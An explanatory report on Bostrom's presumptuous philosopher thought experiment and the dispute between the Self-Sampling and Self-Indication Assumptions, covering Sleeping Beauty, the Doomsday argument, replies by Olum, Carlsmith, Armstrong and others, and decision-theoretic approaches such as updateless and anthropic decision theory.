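# Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher and anthropic reasoning for AI agents

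## The thought experiment and the rule it attacks

The presumptuous philosopher is a thought experiment about how much observers can learn from the fact that they exist. In *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom (2002) sets it in 2100, when physicists have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates, T1 and T2. Under T1, the cosmos is finite and contains a trillion trillion observers (10^24). Under T2, it is finite but much larger, and contains a trillion trillion trillion (10^36). Theoretical considerations favour neither, and the physicists are about to run a simple experiment that will rule one out. A philosopher tells them that "it is completely unnecessary for you to do the experiment", because T2 is already about a trillion times more likely to be true than T1.

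The philosopher argues only that T2 has more observers, so a person was more likely to exist if T2 is true than if T1 is, and has no measurement that the physicists lack. Bostrom, who first described the case in his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability* (2000), regards the conclusion as close to absurd and blames the rule behind it, the Self-Indication Assumption. Others have since defended the rule and accepted the philosopher's conclusion. The dispute also matters in practice for AI agents, because a program may run in thousands of identical copies with no way to tell which copy it is or how many there are.

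### Two rules for learning from one's existence

Anthropic reasoning is reasoning about the world that takes into account that one exists and is a particular observer in it. In a largely uncontroversial case that Bostrom calls Dungeon, a hundred prisoners each have their own cell, and ninety of the cells are blue on the outside and ten are red. A prisoner with no other clue should have a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 90% that their cell is blue. Bostrom generalises this answer into the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. SSA only guides how to set credences, and doesn't assume that a physical process placed observers at random.

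The reference class is the set of observers from which SSA treats you as a random sample, and choosing a different class can change the answer. Joe Carlsmith gives an example in *Learning from the fact that you exist*, an essay that defends SSA's rival. God tosses a fair coin. On heads he makes one person in a white room and nine chimpanzees in a jungle, and on tails he makes ten people in white rooms. You wake up in a white room. If the reference class includes chimpanzees, only a tenth of it would see white walls on heads, while all of it would on tails, so SSA gives heads a credence of 1/11. If the class excludes them, everyone in it sees white walls either way, and heads stays at 1/2. Bostrom easily excludes rocks, plants and bacteria, but he lists many borderline cases, including Neanderthals, people who have never heard of the experiment, and superintelligent computers.

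The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives the same answer however we classify the chimpanzees. Under this rule, your existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers who could be you. If you wake in a white room, you could be any of ten people on tails but only one on heads, so the probability of heads is 1/11.

The name "SIA" has caused some confusion. Bostrom used it only for the extra principle that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses with many observers over hypotheses with few, other things equal. He adds this principle to SSA and calls the full rule "SSA & SIA". Later authors mostly use "SIA" for the full rule, as noted in GreaterWrong's wiki entry *Self-Indication Assumption*. LessWrong's wiki entry *self indication assumption* defines the full rule in one step: you should reason as if you were randomly selected from all possible observers, weighted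 by the probability that each exists.

Carlsmith gives a short proof that the two formulations agree. On a given hypothesis, let r be the number of people in your reference class, and n the number in exactly your epistemic situation, who for all you know could be you. SSA multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by n/r, and Bostrom's extra principle multiplies it by r. Applying both cancels r and multiplies the prior by n. This is SIA in the later sense, which is how the rest of this report uses the name.

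Sleeping Beauty is the standard test case for the two rules. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday, and experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads, they wake her once, on Monday. On tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, erasing her memory of the first waking in between. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads? SSA, with her possible wakings in the experiment as the reference class, gives 1/2, because every waking in that class feels the same whether the coin landed heads or tails. SIA gives 1/3, because there are two wakings that could be this one on tails and only one on heads.

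Bostrom's own answer depends on what else is in Beauty's reference class. If the class also includes her waking moments before and after the experimental awakenings, then, as he divides them, one moment in three matches her situation on heads and two in four on tails, so her credence in heads is 2/5. If the class also includes many outsiders, her credence approaches 1/3.

Bostrom's argument against SIA relies mostly on a different case, Incubator. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads, it makes one room with a black-bearded man inside. On tails, it makes that room and a second one with a white-bearded man inside. The rooms are dark, and everyone knows the set-up. In Bostrom's original, heads produces more observers, but the outcomes are swapped here so that tails does, as in Sleeping Beauty.

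Under SSA, a man in the dark assigns heads a probability of 1/2. When the lights come on and he sees that his beard is black, he moves up to 2/3, because a black beard was certain on heads and only an even chance on tails. Under SIA, he starts at 1/3, and the same evidence brings him to 1/2. A third option is to answer 1/2 at both stages because the coin is fair. Bostrom shows that this is incoherent. A white beard would have proved tails, so seeing a black one must raise the probability of heads.

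### The Doomsday argument, and why anyone wanted SIA

The step from 1/2 to 2/3 in Incubator is a small version of the much more alarming Doomsday argument, which the astrophysicist Brandon Carter conceived in the early 1980s and the philosopher John Leslie first set out in print. Ćirković explains the argument in *Is Many Likelier than Few* with two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million. You draw a ball from one urn without knowing which it is, and the ball is number 7. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability that you drew from the small urn is now 0.99999. In the Doomsday argument, the urns correspond to possible human histories, and the number on the ball corresponds to your birth rank (your position in the sequence of all humans).

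In Bostrom's worked example, the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and someone who starts out 95% confident of the larger figure learns that their birth rank is about 60 billion. By SSA, with all humans as the reference class, the chance of having that rank is one in 200 billion on the first hypothesis and one in 200 trillion on the second. The rank therefore favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, which raises its probability from 5% to about 98%. The calculation uses no evidence about specific risks such as asteroids or nuclear weapons. In general, learning one's rank weights each hypothesis by 1/n, where n is its total number of observers, provided n is at least as large as the rank.

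SIA entered the literature as a reply to the doomsday argument. Dennis Dieks argued along these lines in 1992, though not very clearly. In 1994 Kopf, Krtous and Page showed that SIA exactly cancels the doomsday argument's shift in probability, and Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock seem to have found the same result independently. The idea is that a long-lived species offers more chances to exist at all, which the doomsayer doesn't count. Ćirković remarks that, oddly, none of the papers that proposed or defended the assumption defined it precisely. Bostrom, a critic of the assumption, named and defined it.

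The physicist Ken Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, writes the cancellation as a single application of Bayes' rule. With h for a hypothesis on which n observers ever live, and r for one's birth rank, it comes to this:

P(h | I exist and my rank is r) ∝ P(h) × n × 1/n = P(h)

The factor n is the extra weight SIA gives to a larger population, and 1/n is the chance of having rank r within it. In the example above, the person starts with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of 200 trillion humans. SIA raises the odds to 19,000 to 1, and learning the birth rank divides them by a thousand, which returns them to 19 to 1. Estimates of human survival then depend on the ordinary evidence about asteroids and wars, as most people thought they should.

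### The arithmetic of the philosopher's claim

In the physicists' case there is a factor of n and no 1/n to go with it. The two theories start level, so the odds after applying SIA are

P(T2) : P(T1) = ½ × 10^36 : ½ × 10^24 = 10^12 : 1

which is the philosopher's trillion. The calculation assumes that the additional observers on T2 are people the philosopher could be, for all the philosopher knows. They need not all be. If one observer in a billion is in the philosopher's epistemic situation on either theory, both numbers shrink by a billion and the ratio is the same. SSA, by contrast, looks only at that fraction. Since it is equal on T1 and T2, SSA leaves the odds at one to one and the physicists get on with their experiment.

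The philosopher's initial odds of 10^12 to 1 in favour of T2 are hard to overcome. If earlier results favour T1 by a thousand to one, which would settle many scientific questions, the philosopher still thinks T2 is 10^9 times more likely. If the evidence favours T1 by a million to one, the philosopher still thinks T2 is 10^6 times more likely. The philosopher considers the two theories equally likely only when the evidence favours T1 by a trillion to one.

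Bostrom and Ćirković (2003) wrote a sequel to the story in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, a reply to Olum. In 2200, physicists are divided between two new theories, T3 and T4. The theories agree on the size of the cosmos, but the density of observers is a trillion times higher on T4. Nobody can observe this difference directly, because on both theories civilisations are so sparse that the nearest is almost certainly beyond the horizon. However, an easy experiment could test another point on which the theories differ. The same philosopher, still alive because of advances in medicine, again declares the experiment unnecessary.

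This time the physicists propose a bet. They will pay the philosopher $1,000 if the result favours T4, and will collect $10,000 if it favours T3. At even odds the philosopher would lose $4,500 on average by accepting. But the philosopher considers T4 a trillion times more likely, expects to gain almost the full $1,000, and accepts. The result favours T3, and the philosopher loses the bet. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading, so the philosopher's credence in T3 rises from one in a trillion to about one in a million. The physicists suggest a second run to check the first, and the philosopher cheerfully bets again. Bostrom and Ćirković comment that the philosopher "is making a fool of himself."

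Carlsmith favours SIA but tells a harsher version of the story, with theories T1 and T2. The evidence already favours T1 by a thousand to one when the philosopher bets heavily on T2 in the next experiment and loses. The evidence now favours T1 by a million to one, and the philosopher, who has no cash left, mortgages the house to bet on T2 again and loses that too.

The bets add no new premise to Bostrom's case, and the losses are stipulated. But the bets make clear, as the ratio alone does not, that a person who follows SIA here keeps rejecting a theory through a run of successful predictions that would have convinced any of the scientists present. The physicists could have ignored an eccentric opinion held only before the data arrived.

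### Why rejecting the philosopher means rejecting SIA

Bostrom places the case at the end of a longer argument, which begins by granting that SIA cancels the Doomsday argument. He suspects that this may be the best thing anyone can say for SIA, but he gives it little weight. Adopting SIA only to escape the doomsday conclusion begs the question, unless that conclusion is intolerable and there is no other coherent way to avoid it. Bostrom believes he has another way, which is to let a person's reference class vary from moment to moment, so that no one has to use the doomsayer's choice of class.

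He then considers a case where SIA has nothing to cancel. The factor 1/n came from knowing one's birth rank, so it doesn't apply to someone who doesn't know theirs, and SIA leaves them with a "raw bias towards populous worlds".

The man in the dark room in Incubator is in that position because he can't see the beard that would tell him which room he is in. With one man on heads and two on tails, SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3. If tails instead produces a million men, under SIA he must be 99.9999% sure of tails before he has seen anything. If a wheel of fortune replaces the coin and the million-man outcome has only one chance in a thousand, he should still favour that outcome by about a thousand to one. Bostrom thinks this is wrong, because everything the man knows is consistent with his being alone in the world.

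Bostrom argues that we may well be in the same position ourselves, which is his answer to any defender of SIA who dismisses the example as a peculiarity of the set-up. We know roughly where we come in the sequence of humans, but if there are intelligent species elsewhere, we don't know where we come in the sequence of all observers.

Your birth rank among humans can't substitute for your rank among all observers in the cosmos. If there are many species, finding yourself early in the history of your own is evidence that a large share of species die young, which bears on humanity's prospects. But it isn't evidence about how many species there are, or therefore about the total number of observers, which is where T1 and T2 differ. The Doomsday argument therefore can't supply the missing factor of 1/n, and the philosopher's factor of a trillion remains.

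In both cases, hypotheses that imply different populations start with known probabilities, and the observer learns nothing except that he exists. The philosopher even explains his reasoning to the physicists by taking them through Incubator. (In an earlier wording that Ćirković quotes, the toy example was God's Coin Toss.) Bostrom says that it is hard to see any relevant difference between the cases. If there is none, and the philosopher is wrong about cosmology, then SIA is also wrong in Incubator, whether there are two men or a million. The thought experiment gets its force from this comparison, because few people have firm intuitions about whether a man in a dark room should say 1/2 or 1/3, while many more are sure that nobody can do cosmology by noticing that they exist. Bostrom also has other objections to SIA, among them that it would make an infinite universe certain and that we are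 samples only from the observers who actually exist.

Someone who agrees with Bostrom that the cases are alike, but is convinced that 1/3 is right in the dark room, has a reason to side with the philosopher, as Olum does. According to Bostrom and Ćirković, Olum accepts that the philosopher would be right if the two theories started out equally probable, and disputes only whether they would.

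## Replies to Bostrom's objection

Defenders of SIA disagree about how to answer Bostrom's objection. Some accept the philosopher's conclusion. Others argue that SSA leads to equally extreme conclusions, or that the physicists should not have assigned T1 and T2 equal prior probabilities. A few writers reject both SIA and SSA.

### Accepting the philosopher's conclusion

Olum accepts the conclusion because of a thought experiment about a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and makes ten people on heads and a thousand on tails, each alone in a numbered room. You are one of them and have not yet looked at your number. By SSA, heads has a probability of 1/2, which rises to 0.99 if your number is ten or lower, because everyone has such a number on heads and only one person in a hundred has one on tails. By SIA, tails starts at 0.99, and a low number brings it back to 1/2. If God skipped the toss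 and made both groups, everyone would agree that you are probably in the large group until you see a low number, which matches the SIA pattern. So the dispute is about whether to count possible people in the same way as actual people.

Olum then moves the case to a laboratory, where the right answers are not in dispute. A large pool of subjects wait in separate rooms while an experimenter tosses a coin. Under his random protocol, she calls ten subjects at random on heads, or a thousand on tails. You are a hundred times more likely to be called on tails, so being called is evidence for tails and SIA's figures are correct. Under his guaranteed protocol, she always calls you, and adds nine others on heads or 999 on tails. Being called then gives you no evidence about the coin, so SSA's figures are correct.

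Olum thinks God's coin toss resembles the random protocol, because everyone in God's rooms can reason in the same way. Under the guaranteed protocol, at most ten people can have the guarantee, so if the coin lands tails, at least 990 of the thousand got in some other way. You can't claim a guarantee just because you exist, since existing corresponds to getting the call, which also happens under the random protocol. To claim one, you would have to believe that God was bound to make you however the coin landed.

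He also points to a discontinuity in SSA. Suppose tails produces ten billion people and heads produces N. Under SSA, the probability of heads is 1/2 whenever N is at least one, but zero when N is zero, since you could not then exist on heads. Under SIA, the probability of heads is N/(N + 10^10), which falls gradually to zero as N does.

In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom answers by imagining a heavenly messenger who picks one observer at random from all the possible ones, checks whether that observer exists in the physical world, and reports back. Bostrom agrees that a "yes" would favour populous worlds, just as SIA requires. But the messenger could have reported "no", whereas you could never have learnt that you didn't exist. He argues that only actual observers ever think of themselves as samples, so they are samples only from the observers who exist. On this view, your existence counts against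 hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers at all, but it isn't evidence about how many there are.

Stuart Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, treats existence as ordinary evidence. One of his examples applies to the messenger. You walk through a forest by one of two roads, knowing that someone may have tampered with one of them, and you come out the other side. If tampering meant a roadblock or pink paint, you would conclude that your road was untouched and update in the normal way. Armstrong argues that you should do the same calculation if tampering meant a bomb, even though you would not have survived to learn that your road had been tampered with. It would be odd if your probabilities now depended on whether a traveller on the mined road would have had a few moments to see the bomb coming.

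The example makes it hard to argue that evidence must be something you could have found to be false. It doesn't fully settle God's coin toss, though, because the traveller existed beforehand and had a prior to update, while a person God never makes has no prior. Armstrong extends the argument to the origin of life by imagining a machine that watches the planet from orbit and updates on what it records, whether or not life appears. Someone who shares Bostrom's view can reject this step by arguing that our evidence, unlike the machine's, is about ourselves rather than the planet.

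Olum also accepts a consequence of SIA that many scientists would find harder to accept than the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. John Leslie raised it using a theory on which planets form only near one particular distance from the centre of the galaxy. Suppose this theory and a rival on which planets are everywhere start out equally probable, and astronomers then find that the Sun is at the special distance. SIA makes the rival far more probable because it implies more observers, and the discovery only makes the two equally probable again. The first theory ends up with no advantage, even though it made a risky and correct prediction. Olum concedes that this is "quite counterintuitive", but thinks it follows from treating possible and actual observers alike.

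Joe Carlsmith thinks the philosopher's conclusion is a bad result, but one we should consider accepting. He compares it to the repugnant conclusion in population ethics, the claim that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. Some philosophers accept that claim because the theories that avoid it have worse consequences, and Carlsmith suspects the same is true here.

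He argues partly from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands. She should give each combination of coin and day a probability of 1/4. If she then learns that it isn't both heads and Tuesday, the three remaining combinations are equally likely, so the probability of heads is 1/3. With a million wakings on tails, the same reasoning gives odds of a million to one for tails. Applied to observers instead of wakings, it gives the presumptuous philosopher's odds of a trillion to one. Anyone who accepts 1/3 but rejects the trillion-to-one odds needs to explain where the reasoning goes wrong as the numbers grow.

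Carlsmith adds that the philosopher's arithmetic works only if the extra observers are people you could be. Suppose that on both theories Earth is at the exact centre of a finite sphere of space, that the sphere is larger on T2, and that everyone elsewhere can tell they aren't at the centre. Then you couldn't be any of the additional observers on T2, so SIA favours neither theory. This doesn't answer the objection to SIA, because in reality we have no such knowledge of our location.

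The other qualification is that nobody should be certain of SIA. Someone who gives SIA and SSA equal weight and averages their answers has a credence of about 75% in T2, or odds of three to one. If we can treat the rules as hypotheses and test them, losing a bet would also change how much weight they deserve. Suppose the philosopher is 90% confident in SIA and 10% in SSA, and the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of misleading. A result in favour of T1 would cut the philosopher's confidence in SIA to about one in 55,000. This philosopher would not go on to lose the house, unlike the one in Carlsmith's story. But Bostrom objects to the odds that SIA itself produces, and doubts about SIA don't make those odds more plausible.

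### The same charge against SSA

Bostrom's case is a reason to prefer SSA only if SSA does better. Olle Häggström, in *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), changes a few details so that SSA produces the extreme answer. By 2100, humans have established that they are alone in the universe and have removed every risk of early extinction. Physicists are choosing between two theories, again with 10^24 and 10^36 observers, but this time the theories differ in how long the world will last. As humans are the only observers, people know roughly where they come in the sequence of all observers. The chance of having any particular rank is 1/10^24 on T1 and 1/10^36 on T2, so SSA gives

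P(T1) : P(T2) = ½ × 10^−24 : ½ × 10^−36 = 10^12 : 1

A philosopher who follows SSA can therefore tell the physicists that their experiment is unnecessary because T1 is a trillion times more likely. SIA cancels this factor and leaves the theories equally likely. Häggström notes that if the two philosophers swapped places, neither would want to correct the physicists. He acknowledges that the reasoning is the Doomsday argument in a different setting. He does not conclude that SIA is right, and suspects that we will have to accept something unwelcome whichever rule we choose.

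Bostrom can reply, as he does to the Doomsday argument, that your reference class need not include everyone who will live later. So Häggström's case counts against the version of SSA whose reference class is all observers, which isn't Bostrom's final view. But if one thinker may choose a class that avoids the extreme conclusion, another may choose one that leads to it, and SSA gives no definite answer until someone justifies the choice.

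Katja Grace compares SSA and SIA in one story. Her "unpresumptuous philosopher" follows SSA and doesn't change her view when she hears that T2 has a trillion times as many observers. Later, physicists discover where our planet would be in the cosmos under each theory. She immediately becomes almost certain of T1, because such a small share of T2's observers would be in that position. The presumptuous philosopher, who was almost certain of T2, goes back to even odds. Because both philosophers make an enormous shift and are nearly certain at some point, Grace concludes that extreme confidence is no reason to prefer SSA, and that people who had counted it only against SIA should think better of SIA.

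SIA and SSA still differ in our present situation. We don't know where we come among all observers, so SIA gives extreme answers about cosmology now, while SSA would give them only if we learnt more. Even this difference is disputed. Monton (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument Without Knowledge of Birth Rank*, argues that the Doomsday argument works for someone who doesn't know their rank. If he is right, SIA would have a Doomsday argument to cancel even in cases where Bostrom says there is none. Bradley (2005), in *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank*, defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's attempt fails.

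SSA does worse when the size of the future population depends on an event that hasn't happened yet. Ćirković quotes an example of Bostrom's in which a world government expects a series of gamma-ray bursts, each with a 90% chance of occurring. The government resolves that if a burst happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who ever live. Under SSA, it can now be confident that there will be no bursts, because the colonies built after a burst would make everyone alive today improbably early in human history.

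Ćirković replies that this involves no contradiction, since the future colonists cannot prevent the burst that led to their existence. That is true, but it is still hard to believe that a government can make radiation from space less likely by passing a resolution. SIA leaves the chance of each burst at 90%. Carlsmith thinks examples like this make SSA's extreme answers worse than SIA's, because SSA conflicts with the known chances of physical events, not only with cosmologists' judgement.

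Both rules also have trouble with infinity. If one hypothesis has finitely many observers and another has infinitely many who could be you, SIA gives the infinite one a probability of 1, however unlikely it was beforehand. Bostrom objects that the size of the universe is an open scientific question, which nobody can settle by reasoning alone. Grace replies that SIA has this result only for someone who can't narrow down their location to a finite region. For someone who can, SSA makes a finite universe certain. Suppose you know the universe's age and that it is finite in space. You then know that you have only finitely many predecessors. The chance of being so early in an endless history is zero, so SSA makes you certain that history will end. SIA would leave you unsure.

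Certainty about infinity is therefore a problem for both sides. Carlsmith concedes that SIA has a further problem, because once it has made an infinite universe certain, it gives no clear way to choose between infinite universes. Suppose God tosses a coin and presses a button once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and each press makes infinitely many copies of you. SIA depends on the ratio of the two populations, which isn't well defined.

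### Blaming the prior

Olum doubts that T1 and T2 should have equal prior probabilities. To explain why, he imagines a crank who believes that each planet has 10^(10^100) copies of itself on "other planes". Every reputable scientist thinks the theory is garbage. But the chance that they are all wrong is surely greater than one in 10^(10^100), so by SIA the crank is almost certainly right. To avoid this conclusion, we have to give the theory a prior probability smaller than one in 10^(10^100).

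Olum suggests that a cosmological theory's prior may need to fall in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, and argues that we already reason this way about money. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today, you probably refuse, which suggests that you think the chance of payment is below 10%. You also refuse if the offer is $10 million, so you must think the chance of that payment is below one in ten million. If no offer would tempt you, your credence must fall at least as fast as the promised sum rises. With a similar prior for cosmological theories, T2 starts a trillion times less likely than T1. SIA cancels this difference, so the physicists still need their experiment.

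Bostrom and Ćirković find no reason to accept this prior. Scientists use Occam's razor to avoid unnecessary assumptions and mechanisms, not to avoid large amounts of matter. Cosmologists show no preference for small universes, and many think the universe is infinite. Also, theoretical considerations favour neither theory in the story as Bostrom set it up, so changing the prior changes the example. Häggström is not sure their dismissal of Olum is convincing.

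Bostrom and Ćirković's second story is harder for Olum to answer, because T3 and T4 agree on the size of the cosmos and differ only in how densely observers populate it. A penalty on size affects both theories equally, so SIA again favours the one with more observers by a factor of a trillion. Olum could instead penalise theories in proportion to their number of observers, but Bostrom and Ćirković reply that this would cancel SIA. It would also bring back the Doomsday argument, because SIA would no longer offset the effect of learning your birth rank. Armstrong likewise points out that a follower of SIA who divides the prior of each possible world by its number of observers ends up with SSA.

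The history of astronomy gives little support to a penalty on size. The blog post *In Defense of the Presumptuous Philosopher* (2014) argues that this history favours SIA. It is well established that the Solar System is one of many stellar systems and that the present era is one of many, and both discoveries made our position look less special. Someone who had bet on the larger universe would have done well, but a few successful bets don't come close to justifying odds of a trillion to one. Astronomers have also found more stars and more time, but no more observers so far.

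Ćirković offers a historical case against SIA. If only observers within our event horizon count, SIA favours a universe without such a horizon, but observations since 1998 have suggested that ours has one. This isn't strong evidence against SIA, because the rule as usually stated doesn't exclude observers beyond the horizon.

Armstrong has since returned to the subject of priors, and argues that SIA doesn't favour large populations in general. He imagines a trillion planets and considers what you should expect about them after finding yourself on one, starting from three different priors.

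In the first example, life exists either on all of a trillion planets or on just one, which could be any of them, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Your planet was certain to have life if they all do, but had only a one-in-a-trillion chance if just one does. Finding life on your planet should therefore make you almost certain that life is everywhere, which doubles the expected number of inhabited planets from about half a trillion to a trillion.

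In the second case, each planet independently has a 50% chance of life. Finding life on your own planet is no evidence about the others, so the expected number of planets with life rises by only one half.

The third prior gives equal weight to two theories. In the first, life exists only on planets with oxygen and water, of which there are about a million. In the second, it exists on a hundred billion planets of all kinds. Your planet has oxygen and water, so it is about ten times more likely to have life under the first theory. Taking this into account lowers the expected number of inhabited worlds from about fifty billion to under ten billion.

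These examples show that how SIA treats a theory depends not only on the theory's total population but also on how likely it makes an observer with your evidence. This matters in real cosmology, where a theory with more observers may make observers like us less common. But it doesn't answer Bostrom's case, which has the same structure as Armstrong's first prior. The two hypotheses start out equally likely, and SIA favours the more populous one by a trillion to one.

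Armstrong also argues that ordinary observations should usually outweigh such shifts. Even a factor of 10^36 is only about 120 bits of information, and a short paragraph contains more than that. The philosopher's factor of a trillion is about 40 bits, the same as correctly predicting 40 coin tosses. However, an observation favors one theory only if it is more likely on that theory than on the other, and Bostrom's physicists have no observations of that kind until they run the experiment.

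### Changing the question

The statistician Radford Neal proposes replacing both rules with conditioning on all your evidence except which observer you are. In practice, this means conditioning on the existence of someone with exactly your memories. If each observer has a tiny chance p of having those memories, the chance that at least one of n observers has them is about np. The method therefore favours larger populations as SIA does, until n is so large that such a person almost certainly exists on either theory. Human memories are detailed enough for p to be far below 10^−36, so the method still favours the theory with more observers by about a trillion to one, as the philosopher claims.

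In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam denies that there is a correct credence about which of several subjectively identical observers in the same world you are. No physical process places you in one of them, so reason requires at most that your credences be consistent. Adlam argues that credences this subjective largely can't support conclusions about physics. On this view, the physicists can set their credences in T1 and T2 on scientific grounds, then divide each credence among that theory's observers as they like.

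Adlam's view blocks the philosopher's argument at its first step, but it appears to imply another unpopular answer. In Sleeping Beauty, Beauty should assign heads a probability of 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday. Bostrom showed that the corresponding answers in Incubator are incoherent under ordinary updating rules, so Adlam needs different rules for this kind of belief, and mostly leaves them to future work.

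Adlam also explains why some of these credences seem correct. In Dungeon, Bostrom supports the prisoners' 90% credence in blue by pointing out that if they all bet accordingly, 90% of them win. Adlam replies that a credence used this way merely encodes a practical goal, in this case that as many prisoners as possible win their bets.

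## Choosing a policy instead of a probability

If a credence used for betting only encodes a goal, as Adlam argues, an agent could skip the credence and work out the best action directly from the goal. Wei Dai tried this on Bostrom's case in "Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher", a post on the discussion site LessWrong dated 3 September 2009 in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Three weeks earlier, Dai had introduced what became updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent following UDT chooses the policy that is best by its prior probabilities and follows it without updating on its observations, or even on the fact that it exists.

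Dai adds some stakes to the story. The physicists' experiment costs one dollar. If they skip it and assume T2, they will later design a power plant on that basis, and if T1 is true, the plant will blow up and kill someone. Under UDT each theory keeps its prior probability of 1/2. But about a trillion times as many people face this choice on T2, and they all follow the same policy. Suppose n groups of physicists face it on T1 and 10^12 × n on T2, and that a death is as bad as losing V dollars. Compared with running the experiment, the policy of skipping it is worth

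½ × 10^12 × n × 1 + ½ × n × (1 − V)

which is positive as long as V is below about a trillion dollars. Someone who values a life at $10 million, and adds up gains and losses across people, should skip the experiment.

A follower of SIA reaches the same threshold for a different reason. They give T1 a probability of about one in a trillion, so skipping the experiment loses only a trillionth of a life on average. Under UDT, the factor of a trillion comes from the number of people who each save a dollar, and nobody has to believe that T2 is more likely.

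Dai compares the choice to Eliezer Yudkowsky's puzzle about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people to get a speck of dust in the eye. People who think no number of saved dollars can make up for a death will run the experiment, whatever they think about cosmology. Dai concludes that UDT turns problems of anthropic reasoning into problems of ethics. You could then adjust your ethics to fit your views about probability, do the reverse, or decide that the two should never have been linked. Dai had wavered between the first two.

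### Armstrong's principles and the coupon

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, reaches similar results from three principles. His anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a version of the updateless approach for agents who are unsure which observer they are. It uses the agents' preferences, the links between their decisions, and non-anthropic probabilities, which an outsider would assign without treating anyone's existence as evidence. For a fair coin, these probabilities are always 1/2.

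Armstrong leaves out anthropic probabilities because he thinks the usual reasons for having probabilities fail when there are copies. If Sleeping Beauty guesses tails whenever she wakes, she is right in two thirds of her wakings but only half of the experiments, so the frequency depends on which we count. Betting arguments don't settle the probability either. They show that someone with the wrong credences will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss, but whether Monday's loss and Tuesday's loss add up depends on how much each Beauty cares about the other.

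His first principle is consistency over time. An agent can commit to a future decision, unless her future self has different preferences or won't remember the commitment. Beauty can commit on Sunday to what she will do on Monday and Tuesday, but on Monday she can't commit to a decision for Tuesday, because she will forget.

In Incubator nobody exists before the coin toss to make a commitment, so Armstrong adds a principle, the irrelevance of outside details. If two problems have identical agents, choices, consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide the same way in both, however the problems came about. The men in the dark rooms should therefore act as if they were copies of an earlier man who had made a commitment for them. In support, Armstrong imagines that Beauty has lost all memory of her life before Monday but still has her preferences and knows how the experiment works.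 He thinks it would be odd for her to pay to get those memories back before deciding.

The principle called the irrelevance of inside details applies to agents whose preferences conflict. Under this principle, agents should decide the same way in any two situations that have the same set-up, the same possible linked decisions and the same utilities for each agent. Decisions are linked when they can't vary independently, as when identical copies face the same choice. Armstrong regards this principle as the least intuitive one. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what a decision causes, could object that one copy's choice has no effect on another's. Armstrong replies that even causal decision theorists would want other people, and their own future copies, to follow the principle.

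To apply the principles, suppose that each time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon for x that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. On Sunday she decides how much her later selves should pay. If she cares about their total winnings, perhaps because all the money goes to a cause she supports, she counts a gain of 1 − x twice on tails and a loss of x once on heads:

½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive for any price below £2/3, so she commits to buying below that price. If she cares about average winnings instead, the second waking on tails adds nothing, and the policy is worth

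½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x = ½ − x

so her limit is £1/2. These are also the prices that SIA and SSA would suggest to someone thinking only about the coupon in front of her, since they give tails credences of 2/3 and 1/2. In ADT the probability of tails is 1/2 in both calculations, and the prices differ only because one Beauty adds and the other averages.

The averaging Beauty has a problem similar to SSA's trouble with reference classes. If she averages over ten other people as well as her own wakings, her two gains on tails are divided by twelve and her one loss on heads by eleven. Her limit rises to about 65p, and it approaches £2/3 as the number of outsiders grows. Bostrom's credences for Beauty move in the same way when he adds outsiders to her reference class. Armstrong treats the two effects as close analogues, with the people she cares about in place of the reference class.

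### Two kinds of selfishness

Selfish copies are harder to handle. They describe their preferences in the same words ("everything for me"), but each wants the money to go to a different person. Armstrong names two otherwise identical agents Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. There is a 1/2 probability that the coin lands tails and both exist, a 1/4 probability that it lands heads and only Sleeping Beauty exists, and a 1/4 probability that it lands heads and only Snow White exists.

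A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person with her own body. If only Snow White exists, nothing that happens matters to Beauty, so for her the coupon is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ¼ × (−x) + ¼ × 0 = ½ − 3x/4

This is half the figure for total winnings, and the limit is again £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty also ignores Snow White when both exist. But if only Snow White exists, Beauty thinks of her as herself, because they have the same psychology. The last term is then ¼ × (−x) instead of zero, so the coupon is worth ½ − x and Beauty's limit is £1/2.

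With these two, Armstrong has five kinds of agent:

| Agent | What the agent values | Pays up to | Bets like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-indexical | A cause, regardless of anyone's welfare | £2/3 | SIA |
| Total altruist | The sum of everyone's welfare | £2/3 | SIA |
| Average altruist | The average welfare of the copies | £1/2 | SSA |
| Psychologically selfish | Their own welfare, or that of a lone copy if they don't exist | £1/2 | SSA |
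| Physically selfish | The welfare of their own body only | £2/3 | SIA |

Armstrong originally thought that all selfish agents bet like SSA. He changed his mind after a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, in which a commenter called lackofcheese worked out the £2/3 figure. Another participant defended £1/2, arguing that someone who would have been in your cell if the coin had landed differently is no more "you" than the person in the next cell.

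According to lackofcheese, an agent who would pay at most £1/2 for the coupon would, strangely, pay up to £2/3 once she was told which cell she was in, even though the cell doesn't affect the payoff. She would refuse the coupon at 60p while knowing that she would accept it once she learnt her cell, whichever it was. To avoid this, she has to keep thinking of a possible occupant of the other cell as herself even after she knows that she isn't there.

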